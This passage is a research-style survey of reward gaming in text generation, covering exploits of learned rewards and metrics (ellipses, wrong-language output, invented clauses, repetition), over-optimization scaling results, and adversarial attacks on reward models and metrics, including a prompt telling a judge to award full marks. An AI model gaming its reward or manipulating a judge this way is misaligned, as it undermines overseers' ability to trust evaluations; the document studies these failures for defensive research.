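BLEU applies the same count to every text instead of extrapolating, so an analyst can work out its errors from the formula. It scores paraphrases too low and sentences that drop a "not" too high. How closely it tracks quality can still change as the outputs change, as happened when captions were optimized for SPICE. With a learned reward, researchers also cannot know what score a strange text will get until they try it. They can look for errors by testing the network on deliberately altered sentences, but a policy tries far more texts during training.

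### Three faults in the ratings

*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) traces exploitable errors in a learned reward to three causes. Raters may mislabel a group of texts in the same way, the texts chosen for rating may contain an accidental link between some feature and quality, or the ratings may not cover the kind of text the policy later writes.

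To control each cause separately, they turned Sudoku into a text task. The model reads the first 36 to 80 cells of a valid grid and writes the rest, and a program can check whether the result is valid. The reward is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the grid is valid. Pang and colleagues planted one fault in each classifier's training data:

| Cause | Planted fault | Classifier's test accuracy | After reinforcement learning |
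|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic mislabelling | 500 of 1,000,000 grids wrongly labelled valid, all ending in 7 | 99.3% | reward above 0.8, under 15% of grids valid |
| Accidental link | 99.9% of invalid grids repeat a number among the last nine | 99.9% | 93% of outputs without a repeat invalid, with an average reward of 0.98 |
| Missing coverage | every grid ends in 1 | 96.5% | reward above 0.8, under 10% of grids valid |

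In the first experiment, only the mislabelled grids ended in 7, so the classifier learned to label any grid ending in 7 as valid. It accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that the researchers tried. Soon about 85% of the policy's outputs ended in 7, although only 0.1% of correct completions do. The same mislabelled grids did far less damage when a model was trained to imitate the examples labelled valid, and that model completed 74.7% of grids correctly. Imitation reproduces a fault about as often as it occurs in the data, while reinforcement learning makes the fault more frequent as long as it increases the reward.

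The third experiment measured extrapolation error directly. The classifier wrongly accepted one of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1 and 659 of 1,000 invalid grids ending in other digits.

Pang and colleagues used small models, and in the Sudoku experiments they chose the KL penalty that produced the highest reward, a choice that favours exploitation. Their results therefore show that a reward with 99% accuracy can fail completely, but not how often this happens in practice.

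The same pattern appeared in real translation data. Experts had marked the errors in Chinese-to-English translations, and a network learned to predict, for each word, whether it was in an error-free stretch. The experts had found no error in 98.3% of the ellipses ("..."). After training with the network's predictions as its reward, the policy put an ellipsis in more than three quarters of its translations. Its BLEU score, which was not part of the reward, never exceeded 21.0, while the imitation model scored 23.1.

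When Pang and colleagues retrained the reward and the policy, the exploit changed, and the policy favoured the word "conduct", which experts had rated error-free about 95% of the time. In one translation, 66 countries "have been able to conduct the evidence". In another run, "in accordance with" became frequent. Every run used the same ratings, so a developer could not have used them to list the exploits reliably in advance, as one can for BLEU. Pang and colleagues suspect that banning particular words would only lead the policy to others, perhaps harder to notice.

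Two further experiments involved texts that the ratings barely covered. In one, the policy had to write a summary faithful to every article in a group, and a faithfulness classifier provided the reward. The shortest summary in the classifier's training data had seven tokens, but over 90% of the trained policy's summaries had at most two, too few to contradict anything.

The other experiment used BLEURT as the reward for German-to-English translation. BLEURT on the test set rose from 63.9 to 65.5, but translations of long passages became more and more repetitive. Of the 247,157 rated translations used to train BLEURT, only 58 had more than 40% of their three-word sequences repeated. BLEURT did not penalize such repetition. On long passages, it gave translations with more than 40% repetition an average score of 42.7, and those with under 20% an average of 42.3. Repetition remained a problem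 even with a large KL penalty.

### The over-optimization curve

Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurements of how far a policy can be optimized against a learned reward before quality falls. Asking people to judge every policy would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold model's scores for the policy's outputs.

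They applied optimization pressure in two ways. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy's weights alone, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning, here PPO, changes the weights. In both cases they measured the distance from the starting model as d = √KL. For best-of-n they used

$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is about 5.9 for 1,000 samples and 10 for 60,000. Later theory, as *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) explains, treats this expression as an upper bound. The gain R in gold score followed two formulas:

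$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}}-\beta_{\text{bon}}\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

The constants α and β are fitted to the data, and this β is not the weight of the KL penalty. A larger α makes the early gain faster, and a larger β makes the decline start earlier and fall more steeply. The gain peaks where its derivative is zero, at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The formulas predict that the gain falls back to zero when the KL reaches 4 times its value at the peak under best-of-n, and about 7.4 times under reinforcement learning.

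Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it still held when they ran the experiment with up to 60,000. The β coefficient shrank smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, so larger reward models withstood more optimization. Proxies of every size did little better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mainly to extrapolation error, since independent noise alone would let the gold score keep rising.

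Two of their results were surprising. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score that the policy reached at a given KL distance, so it had the same effect as stopping early, although they warn that this may depend on their training settings. The gold score also peaked at almost the same KL distance for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, though one might expect the larger model to exploit the proxy's flaws sooner.

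The gold model is also a neural network, built much like the proxies. If it shares a flaw with a proxy, exploiting that flaw counts as an improvement in the experiment. The curves therefore show only the exploitation of flaws that the gold model doesn't share, and people might see quality start to fall earlier.

### What later work confirmed and revised

The rise and fall has appeared in different settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tested best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found that accuracy rose and then fell as n grew. Each problem has a known answer, so the decline cannot be an artifact of a gold model.

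Not every imperfect reward produces this curve. Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, the expected true reward of best-of-n either moves in one direction as n grows or turns exactly once. It can therefore rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall steadily. Khalaf and colleagues call the rise and fall inevitable, but their theorem also allows steady improvement. Because the true reward turns at most once, a developer who can measure true quality at a few values of n can find the best one without trying them all.

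Gao and colleagues saw that more preference data helped, but they could not find a clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. In their model, no policy that learns from M comparisons and stays within a KL budget K can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. Even if the best of them could be identified perfectly from the data, the gain would be limited, because the best of N draws from a normal distribution is only about σ√(2 log N) above the average, where σ is the spread of true quality among responses. Beyond a KL budget of roughly log(pM), where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, the data support no further gain, and more optimization risks exploiting the proxy. Ten times as many comparisons therefore raise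 the safe KL budget by only about 2.3.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, trained small proxies on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons, and recorded the best gold score that each proxy could select. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that score, log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%, so its results barely distinguish the two logarithmic rules. √log M fit better for the larger proxies. All these tests selected from fixed pools of answers, and it is still unknown whether the same rule holds when training changes the policy's weights.

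Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that a more accurate judge can be a worse reward. They trained language models to decide which of two stories is better. Some gave only a verdict, while others wrote out their reasoning first. A gold judge with 32 billion parameters, trained on Reddit votes, supplied the labels. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size, but the verdict-only judges trained the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. Their average lead at the peak was 126 Elo points, a gap at which the stronger side wins about two thirds of the time.

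A more accurate judge is not always a better reward. One reasoning judge worked better as a reward when saved partway through its training, at 79.2% accuracy, than it did later, at 82.3%. A policy trained with another fine-tuned reasoning judge reached an Elo rating of 803 but then fell to 501. That was below the 542 of a policy trained with the same kind of judge that had not been fine-tuned.

Raychev and colleagues found that larger policies peaked earlier when trained with reasoning judges. A policy with 8 billion parameters peaked at around step 130 and one with 4 billion at around step 320, while smaller ones were still improving near the end. This complicates Gao and colleagues' finding on policy size but does not strictly contradict it, because they measured the peak in KL rather than in steps. Raychev and colleagues also found that weakening the KL penalty did no harm, though they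 tested only one range, with a verdict-only judge.

There is reason to doubt the verdict-only judges' lead, however, because the gold judge was itself a verdict-only model from the same family. The policies may have exploited flaws that it shared with their rewards. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best verdict-only policy began with the same line, yet the gold judge still rated them highly. When Raychev and colleagues showed 80 pairs of stories to a different judge, it chose the verdict-only policy's story 42 times, close to the 40 expected by chance.

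### A reward model that was right 99.5% of the time

A reward model's high accuracy also proved misleading in translation. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to improve how a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Chat, translates colloquial video subtitles. For each passage, they collected a weak translation from that model and a strong one from GPT-4o. They trained a reward model to score the strong one higher, and it ranked 99.5% of pairs correctly. They then trained the small model on this reward with GRPO.

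The reward rose steadily and the translations stayed a normal length, so the training curves showed no sign of a problem. But the translations were worse than those of a model trained to imitate translations of the same passages. The policy had learned to add content that was not in the source, and the reward model scored these additions highly.

Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o score the outputs during training. The gap between its scores for the strong translations and for the policy's own shrank and then widened, while the reward model's scores indicated continuous improvement. They attribute this to distribution shift, because the only weak translations the reward model had learned from came from the policy before training.

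The 99.5% also came from an easier task than the reward model faced later. One system wrote all the strong translations and another wrote all the weak ones, so any consistent difference in style was enough to tell them apart. During training the reward model had to rank several translations by the same policy, and the test set contained no such pairs. As a judge, GPT-4o may also favour its own wording, since it had written the strong translations. Li and colleagues later retrained the reward model as the policy changed and added a BLEU-based signal.

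### Scoring without a reference

The reward model for subtitles had no reference to check the policy's inventions against. Quality-estimation metrics have the same handicap, and Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, catalogued what policies do with it. They studied xCOMET, whose scores run up to 100, and MetricX, whose scores run from −25 to a perfect 0. On the MetricX scale a minor error costs about 1 point and a major error about 5. One test sentence, about making gymnastics safe for athletes, was to be translated from English into Chinese:

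| Output | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|
| A translation into Korean | 97.90 | −2.36 |
| An English paraphrase of the source | 99.19 | −3.08 |
| A Chinese translation with an invented clause | 81.06 | −2.05 |
| A Chinese translation followed by a copy of itself | 89.97 | −2.91 |

The paper prints the second xCOMET score as −99.19, apparently by mistake, since xCOMET does not produce negative scores. The invented clause says that athletes can concentrate on training without worrying about safety. MetricX rates all four outputs as no worse than a translation with about three minor errors, and it rates the one with the invented clause best.

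Liu and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter translation model, LLaMAX3, with MetricX as the only reward. The share of outputs in the wrong language rose from 7.7% to 92.4%. Scores on a multilingual version of BLEU fell from 15.7 to 1.5 when translating out of their seven test languages, and from 18.8 to 3.3 when translating into them. The average output shrank from 83 tokens to 40, while the references averaged 62.

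Repeating the translation exploits the input format of these metrics. Both can score a translation with or without a reference, and any reference goes in the same input as the translation. An output that contains the same sentence twice therefore looks like a translation next to a matching reference. After training on the quality-estimation reward alone, a model with half a billion parameters repeated the translation in every output, but the larger models did not.

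The wrong-language exploit has a different cause from the errors on unfamiliar text described earlier. Without a reference, MetricX receives only the source and the output, neither of which includes the user's choice of language. The Korean sentence would be a good answer to a request for Korean, and it must get the same score when the user asked for Chinese. More training data cannot fix this, because the input would still lack the necessary information. Wang and colleagues call it compression when an evaluator assigns the same score to behaviours that differ in ways people care about.

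A reference supplies much of the missing information because it is in the requested language, has about the right length and contains only what is in the source. Against a Chinese reference, BLEU would score the Korean sentence and the English paraphrase close to zero, and the invented clause would lower the precision of the translation containing it.

Lacking a reference and using a trained network are separate weaknesses. A word-overlap score is also easy to exploit without a reference. If ROUGE compared a summary with the article instead, copying the article would score best. BLEURT always has a reference, yet Pang and colleagues found that it tolerated repetition, and other training runs that used it as the reward produced universal translations. A reference protects against exploitation only to the extent that the network uses it. Liu and colleagues gave xCOMET and MetricX the references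 when evaluating their finished models, but still assigned the lowest possible score to every output in the wrong language so that the models could not gain from it.

Gao and colleagues' proxies and the reward model for subtitles all scored outputs without a reference, which may have contributed to their failures along with their being learned. Researchers could separate these two possible causes by training one policy with MetricX in each of its modes, since the same network can score with or without a reference. Liu and colleagues used only the mode without references because they had only untranslated text to train on.

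## What adversarial inputs reveal about each kind of score

Researchers can find out which bad texts a score overrates without the compute needed to train a policy, by testing the score directly on texts whose quality they already know. A fixed-edit test damages many texts in the same way, such as by deleting "not" or changing a number, and records how the score changes. An automated search tries thousands of edits and keeps those that change the score most. A sampling test draws many outputs from an ordinary model and checks the highest-scoring ones for errors. Fixed edits put no optimization pressure on the score, sampling applies a little, and a search can apply a great deal.

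### Damaging a text on purpose

Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, wrote 34 templates for altering good text in six tasks, among them translation, summarization and image captioning. One turns "It will rain on Monday" into "It will not rain on Monday". Fifteen computer science graduates rated how much damage each template does, and the researchers compared their ratings with the reactions of 25 metrics:

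$$s=\big(h(\hat p)-h(p)\big)-\big(f(\hat p)-f(p)\big)$$

Here p is the original text, p̂ is the altered text, h is the human score and f is the metric's score, with both scores scaled from 0 to 1. If the human score drops by 0.8 and the metric's score drops by 0.1, s is −0.7, which means the metric penalizes the error too little.

In translation, BERTScore, BLEURT and MoverScore (another metric built on embeddings) fell far less than the human scores when a template added a negation, substituted an antonym, or changed a name or number. These three were among the metrics that agreed best with people on ordinary outputs. A network trained on human ratings can therefore miss a reversed meaning, as BLEU does with the sentence about the doctor. BLEURT and MoverScore penalized jumbled word order much as people did, but BERTScore did not. BERTScore did better than BLEURT when a template spelled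 out a number in words, which doesn't change the meaning. One weakness of the design is that the graduates gave each template a single penalty, although dropping a word can ruin one sentence and barely affect another.

A metric may lower its score for an error and still rank the wrong text first. *ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) tested ranking with 36,476 examples from 146 language pairs. Each example has a source, a reference, a good translation and a worse one with a known type of error. A metric passes if it scores the good translation higher, and ties count as failures. The table converts the paper's correlations into pass rates, where guessing would give about 50%.

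| Better at catching it | Error in the worse translation | BLEU | chrF | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap scores | added content | 87% | 82% | 72% | 72% |
| Overlap scores | a similar but wrong language | 83% | 85% | 77% | 52% |
| Learned scores | a word that is too specific | 8% | 15% | 60% | 66% |
| Learned scores | an antonym or a false implication | 12% | 35% | 70% | 63% |
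| Learned scores | a wrong pronoun or connective | 48% | 70% | 85% | 82% |
| Neither | a word that is too general | 7% | 20% | 51% | 56% |
| Neither | wrong numbers, names, dates or units; nonsense words | 29% | 43% | 57% | 51% |
| Both | missing content | 72% | 89% | 91% | 90% |

BLEU does much worse than guessing because in many examples the wrong translation is a near copy of the reference, while the good one uses different words. One reference reads "Michael Jackson, Prince and Madonna were, however, influences on the album". The wrong translation only replaces "Madonna" with "Garza", and its BLEU score is 0.70, ignoring capitals and punctuation. The good translation begins "The record was influenced by Madonna" and scores 0 because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference.

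Other failures are ties. If the reference has "hated", for example, BLEU gives "loathed" and "loved" the same score. In training, a tie doesn't favour either word, whereas a reversed ranking pushes the policy towards the wrong text.

The row for errors in numbers and names seems to contradict *BLEU Meets COMET* (Glushkova, Zerva and Martins, 2023), which describes overlap scores as sensitive to such errors and learned metrics as sometimes unreliable on them. Both can be right, because a wrong number always lowers BLEU if the right one would have matched the reference, but a faithful rewording usually lowers it more. An overlap score therefore ranks a correct translation above one with a wrong number when the two are otherwise worded alike, but usually not when the correct translation is a paraphrase.

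Overlap scores have trouble with negation too. *It's not a Non-Issue* (2020) compared how people and three overlap metrics ranked the translation systems in a 2018 competition. For most language pairs, the metrics' rankings agreed less with people's on sentences containing a negation, or only slightly more. BLEU did worst of the three. Given these results and those of Sai and colleagues, both kinds of reward probably fail to penalize negation errors.

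Some errors can't be detected from the reference because it omits the relevant fact. In one ACES example, the German source specifies a female baker, the English reference says only "the baker", and the two candidate translations say "the female baker" and "the male baker". BLEU must score them equally. COMET also reads the source, but it passed only about 55% of such tests, while COMETKiwi, which uses no reference, passed 84%. So although references protected against several exploits in the previous section, they can also lead a learned metric to rely too little on the source.

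The metrics without references did worse in other respects. COMET-QE, an early example, passed only 23% of the tests on added content and 25% of those on the wrong language, so it usually scored the bad translation higher. Years later, policies trained on rewards without references exploited both weaknesses by inventing clauses and answering in the wrong language.

### Letting the score choose

COMET had already passed a simple test on numbers. In a 2021 evaluation, it mostly scored a correct translation above the same translation with its numbers swapped. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used a harder test in which candidates differ in many ways at once. For each of about 2,000 sentences, half in each direction between German and English, they drew 100 translations from an ordinary model. They then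 selected the one with the highest average score when each of the samples served in turn as the reference:

$$y^*=\arg\max_{h\in C}\;\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{h'\in C}u(x,h,h')$$

The method uses a metric to choose, from a set of sampled translations of the source, the one most similar to the rest, so it needs no human reference. With COMET as the metric, it chose a translation in which a musician left a band in 1980, although the source gives 1970. In several such cases, most of the other samples had the right number.

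A manual check separated real errors from harmless differences such as "3 pm" and "15:00":

| Metric that selected the translation | Numbers translated wrongly |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4% |
| chrF++ | 4.6% |
| COMET, 2020 version | 7.2% |
| COMET, 2021 version trained on expert error annotations | 16.6% |

To find out why, Amrhein and Sennrich changed one item at a time in human translations and measured how far the average score fell. With the 2020 version of COMET, it fell by 0.037 for a number, 0.068 for a name and 0.232 for a random noun. The penalty for a wrong number explains why COMET passed the simpler test, but it was so small that slightly better wording elsewhere in the sentence could outweigh it. In training, too, a policy's reward rises despite an error whenever something else in the same output adds more than the error subtracts.

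Altering numbers or names lowered BLEU more (1.7 points out of 100 in each case) than altering nouns (1.05). Translators vary their nouns more than their numbers, so a noun often didn't match the reference translation even before it was altered. The gap therefore doesn't show that BLEU gives more weight to important words.

The figure of 16.6% probably overstates the danger in training, where the reference is usually a human translation rather than a sample from the model. When Amrhein and Sennrich selected samples by their similarity to two human references, the 2021 COMET's score for how well numbers match the source rose from 82 to 91 out of 100 for German to English, level with BLEU. For English to German, it rose from 77 to 86, while BLEU scored 92.

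Amrhein and Sennrich also tried to repair COMET. They damaged numbers and names in about 61,000 translations, lowered the human ratings by a fixed penalty, and added these examples to the roughly 640,000 used for training. With the largest penalty, COMET's average sensitivity to a wrong number rose from 0.037 to 0.393, slightly more than its sensitivity to a wrong noun. Its agreement with human ratings of ordinary translations stayed the same. Yet replacing a single digit still lowered the score less than misspelling a noun, even though the new training data included single-digit replacements. In the selection test, the retrained COMET did better than chrF++ on numbers for German to English but worse than both overlap metrics for English to German. Increasing the share of damaged examples did not help further. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that COMET's pretrained network represents different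 numbers almost identically, and that later training can hardly undo this.

### Searching for harmful edits

An automated search can find a metric's weaknesses without a prepared list of errors. Huang and Baldwin (2023), in *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*, ran four search programs against BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET, but not BLEU. They started from 19,000 German-to-English translations and looked for small edits that lowered the score by more than one standard deviation but left the text about as fluent.

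The most effective program against BERTScore and BLEURT used a language model's suggestions to replace, insert or merge words. It succeeded on over 98% of sentences for those two metrics and on about 20% for COMET. COMET was more sensitive to deleted words, and deletion succeeded on 50% to 53% of sentences. Edits to single characters succeeded on 7% to 18% of sentences across the three metrics.

Some edits may have made the translation worse and deserved a lower score, so people rated 2,800 of the edited translations and their originals. Huang and Baldwin compared the drop in the metric's score with the drop in the human rating for every combination of metric, search program and year of data. In 25 of 36 combinations, the metric's score fell significantly more. When "a large pot" became "a large casserole", for example, COMET's score fell by 2.4 standard deviations and the human rating by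 less than 1. The search kept only edits that had sharply lowered the metric's score, which made this result more likely. The study therefore shows that unfair penalties are easy to find, but not how common they are.

Unfair penalties are less dangerous in training than unfair rewards, but they discourage the policy from using good wordings, as BLEU's low scores for paraphrases do. The finding weakens one argument for learned metrics, which is that they tolerate rewording. They do so better than BLEU, but not reliably.

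Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, searched in the opposite direction, for edits that raise a score. They treat reward models as one kind of text scorer, along with retrievers, which find passages for a search query, and rerankers, which put those passages in order. All three assign a number to a text, so they define failure the same way for each, as a worse text scoring higher than a better one.

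For reward models, they took 100 prompts with one good and three rejected answers, all of which the tested models had ranked correctly. The search then edited the rejected answers for up to 512 steps, trying up to 256 variants at each step. In a separate test, the researchers inserted an unrelated sentence into the good answer and counted how often its score rose. They also trained a second reward model on a mixture of such attacks:

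| Attack | Success against the original reward model | Success after training on attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Typos; words deleted, repeated or swapped | 93% | 63% |
| Replacements guided by the model's internal gradients | 95% | 65% |
| Replacements proposed by a language model | 99% | 97% |
| An unrelated sentence inserted | 2.3% | 0.03% |

The 99% figure partly reflects the size of the search, and Tamber and colleagues warn that a smaller search makes models look more robust than they are. The number of edits needed is more informative. When a language model proposed the replacements, the training raised the average from 49 to 83 edits, although the success rate hardly changed. The test is valid only if the rejected answer is still worse than the good one after all these edits, and no person checked the edited answers.

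Inserted sentences raised scores far more often for retrievers (31%) and rerankers (21%) than for reward models. Training a model to resist one kind of attack did not always protect it against another. After a reranker was trained to resist typos, inserted sentences succeeded slightly more often (23%). Training rerankers on inserted sentences nearly eliminated that weakness but left them as vulnerable to edits as before. For reward models, the same training also reduced the success rate of typo attacks, from 93% to 85%.

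### Training a model to attack

Edits of single words keep the search close to an existing text. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, instead trained a language model to write bad answers from scratch that a chosen reward model scores highly. Their method, Adv-RM, uses a second reward model as a rough check on quality:

$$R_{\text{adv}}=\begin{cases}R_1-\lambda R_2 & \text{if } R_1>T\\ R_1-C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

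R₁ is the score from the target, R₂ the score from the second model, and T the average score that the target gives to ordinary answers to the same prompt. The constant C keeps the second case worse than the first. The attacker must therefore produce answers that score above T with the target, and it then earns more for those that the second model rates badly. With λ set at 8 or more, a low R₂ counts for much more than a high R₁.

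They attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of a standard benchmark. An attack succeeded if people agreed that the answer preferred by the reward model was actually the worse one. For comparison, they tried swapping in synonyms and simply training an ordinary policy on the target for three times as long as was best for quality:

| Target | Adv-RM | Synonym swaps | Ordinary training, too long |
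|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 13% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79% | 18% | 18% |

Each reward model had a different weakness. Skywork gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and Nemotron-4 to answers without punctuation. The largest model was only slightly harder to attack than the second largest. When Llama 405B was used as a judge, it confirmed only 24% of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron, while people confirmed 83%. Both models belong to the Llama family, so they may share the flaw.

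Bukharin and colleagues found that the attacks transferred poorly between reward models, with some weak transfer involving Skywork and none between the two Nemotron models. This gives some support for combining rewards, since a second model could give a low score to an answer that misleads the first, but the method produces part of the result. In the attacks on Skywork and Nemotron-4, the attacker was rewarded for answers that Llama-Nemotron, the second reward model, scored badly, so those attacks could hardly transfer to Llama-Nemotron. The attacks on Llama-Nemotron are better evidence, because they used an unrelated in-house model as the check and still did not transfer to Nemotron-4.

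Disagreement between two reward models was a useful sign of low quality only among extreme answers. In a simulation that used a stronger model as the gold standard, disagreement correlated with quality at −0.70 among the attacker's answers, but only −0.05 among ordinary ones. A penalty for disagreement would therefore catch nonsense but add mostly noise when choosing between two normal answers.

Retraining worked better here than it had for COMET. After two rounds, each adding about 1,000 attack examples to the training data, the same attack no longer succeeded. Policies trained on the hardened reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps. Tamber and colleagues saw a smaller benefit. When a language model judged the comparisons, policies trained on their hardened reward models won about 46% of the time and lost 39% to 43%. These policies also stayed closer to the starting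 model.

### Testing one metric's attacks on the others

Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2025), in *Reliability Crisis of Reference-free Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction*, studied metrics that judge corrections of ungrammatical sentences without a reference. They designed a separate attack for each metric, then scored every attack with all of them. SOME combines neural network estimates of grammar, fluency and preserved meaning, but gives meaning a weight of only 2%. Scribendi awards a point if a language model assigns the corrected sentence a higher probability than the original and the wording is still similar. IMPARA uses a neural network's quality score but rejects corrections that are too far from the original in meaning. The last type of metric uses a general language model to give marks from 1 to 5.

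The attack on SOME gave the same answer to every input, a short, grammatical remark about the weather. Changing one word per sentence was usually enough against Scribendi. The attack on IMPARA looked up well-written sentences on a similar topic, and the attack on the prompted judges was an instruction to award full marks.

| System | SOME | Scribendi | IMPARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score by any of ten genuine systems | 0.846 | 2,200 | 0.763 |
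| Attack on SOME | **1.013** | −4,384 | 0.000 |
| Attack on Scribendi | 0.794 | **4,179** | 0.587 |
| Attack on IMPARA | 0.857 | −3,957 | **0.911** |
| Attack on prompted judges | 0.789 | −4,384 | 0.000 |

The attacks designed for SOME, Scribendi and IMPARA each beat every genuine system on their target metric. The attack on prompted judges beat every genuine system in five of six tests, which combined three language models with two ways of presenting the corrections. The attacks usually scored very poorly on metrics they weren't designed for, except that the attack on IMPARA also beat every genuine system on SOME. SOME and IMPARA both base most of their score on the corrected sentence alone, so a fluent sentence can score well on both even if its content differs from the original.

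Goto and colleagues then combined the metrics by ranking all 14 systems on each one and averaging the ranks. No attack came first, but when the combination was SOME, Scribendi and IMPARA, the attack on IMPARA placed fifth because it ranked second, twelfth and first on the three metrics. A larger combination of nine scores pushed this attack down, but six of those scores came from prompted judges, and the attack on those judges placed sixth, ahead of several genuine systems. Adding more metrics helps little if the new ones share a weakness, because that weakness then has more weight in the average.

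Each of these attacks also had only one target. Goto and colleagues leave open whether someone could design an attack on the whole combination. A policy trained on a mixed reward would in effect be attacking the whole combination.

### From a flaw to an exploit

A flaw in a score matters in training only if the policy can find outputs that exploit it. In the previous section's example, training raised a bad output from 0.1% of answers to 96%. Under the same pressure, an odd string that the starting model would produce once in 10²⁰ attempts would still be far too rare to appear. A policy cannot learn from an output it never samples, so it can reach such a string only through small changes that each raise the reward.

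In a simulation, Bukharin and colleagues compared a policy trained with Adv-RM to an ordinary policy trained for too long on the same reward model. They counted an attack as a strict success if the target reward model scored the answer above average while the gold model placed it far below normal quality. On new prompts, Adv-RM succeeded every time. The ordinary policy succeeded in 1.3% of cases, and many of its answers were still good apart from quirks such as excessive formatting. Both policies started from the same language model, so the ordinary policy could have learned to produce the bad answers, but ordinary training rarely led to them.

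Training can also reveal flaws that no checklist covers. Policies that Pang and colleagues trained with a translation reward overused ellipses and the word "conduct", and few people would have thought to test the reward for either. Checklists mostly start from a good text and add one fault, whereas a policy late in training may write text with many faults at once, or a universal translation unrelated to the source.

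A search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety for a similar reason. Adv-RM's failure after two rounds of retraining shows only that the reward model resists Adv-RM, and the model may still have other flaws. Adv-RM also tends to miss errors that its two reward models share, because it gives the attacker little reward for an answer that both overrate. Those errors would remain if a developer combined the two models.

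## Training the same model on each reward

The natural way to find out which flaws a policy exploits is to train copies of one model on different rewards and compare the results. This requires a judge that was not used as a reward in training. Human raters are expensive, so researchers usually rely on other automatic metrics, which may share the reward's flaws.

### When the judge resembles the reward

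Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, call this problem metric interference. It arises when developers use the same metric, or a related one, both to build a system and to evaluate it. Their main test involved choosing among finished translations. Tower-v2-7B, a language model specialized in translation, wrote 20 Chinese versions of each English sentence. A metric then selected the version most similar to the others, as in Amrhein and Sennrich's test of COMET. The first row gives the scores without any selection:

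| Metric that selected | BLEU | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.46 | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 87.27 |
| BLEU | 44.34 | 42.99 | 87.17 | 72.79 | 86.82 |
| COMET | 40.21 | 39.75 | **88.38** | 72.55 | 87.95 |
| BLEURT | 39.14 | 38.91 | 87.06 | **74.33** | 87.61 |

Selecting translations with COMET raised COMET by 1.2 points and lowered BLEU by 4.3. Between ordinary systems, a COMET gain of more than 1 point normally means that people prefer the higher-scoring one over 90% of the time. Pombal and colleagues warn that inferring human preference this way overstates the improvement when COMET has selected the translations.

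In this table, COMET and BLEURT each fell slightly when the other was used for selection. In the other three language directions that Pombal and colleagues tested, all the learned metrics moved together. Checking a gain from COMET with BLEURT would therefore have confirmed it in three of the four directions. The two metrics' scores for individual translations have a correlation of 0.75, which Pombal and colleagues attribute to similar training data and network designs.

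When a larger Tower model replaced the smaller one, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction on more than 70% of individual sentences. When COMET selection produced the change, they moved together on about 63%, and on about a third COMET rose while chrF fell. COMET also tended to rise where chrF stayed the same. Human scores from the 2024 WMT competition, an annual contest for translation systems, showed the same distortion. A Tower system that used COMET to select its translations ranked first in all 11 language pairs by automatic metrics, but not by human ratings.

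Replacing COMET with another judge did not solve the problem. Pombal and colleagues measured how well each metric ranked that Tower system against its competitors, on a scale where 1 means the same rankings as people with the same confidence. COMET scored 0.828 despite the interference, xCOMET 0.820, MetricX 0.822 and chrF only 0.596. Their remedy, MintAdjust, learns from unaffected translations to predict COMET from several other metrics, then replaces the real score with the prediction. It also reached 0.828 overall, and did slightly better than COMET among the strongest systems (0.685 against 0.678). When it used only word-overlap scores as inputs, it dropped to 0.607, which shows that a judge can have very different flaws from the reward and still be too inaccurate to help.

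Interference was milder when the metrics filtered training data instead. Pombal and colleagues trained a small model on 80,000 translation pairs that a metric had picked from 10 million. Each metric favoured the model trained on its own selection, but word-overlap and learned scores both usually rose compared with random selection. They left training on a metric as a reward to later work, and expected it to distort scores less than direct selection does. The runs described below show that it can distort them far more.

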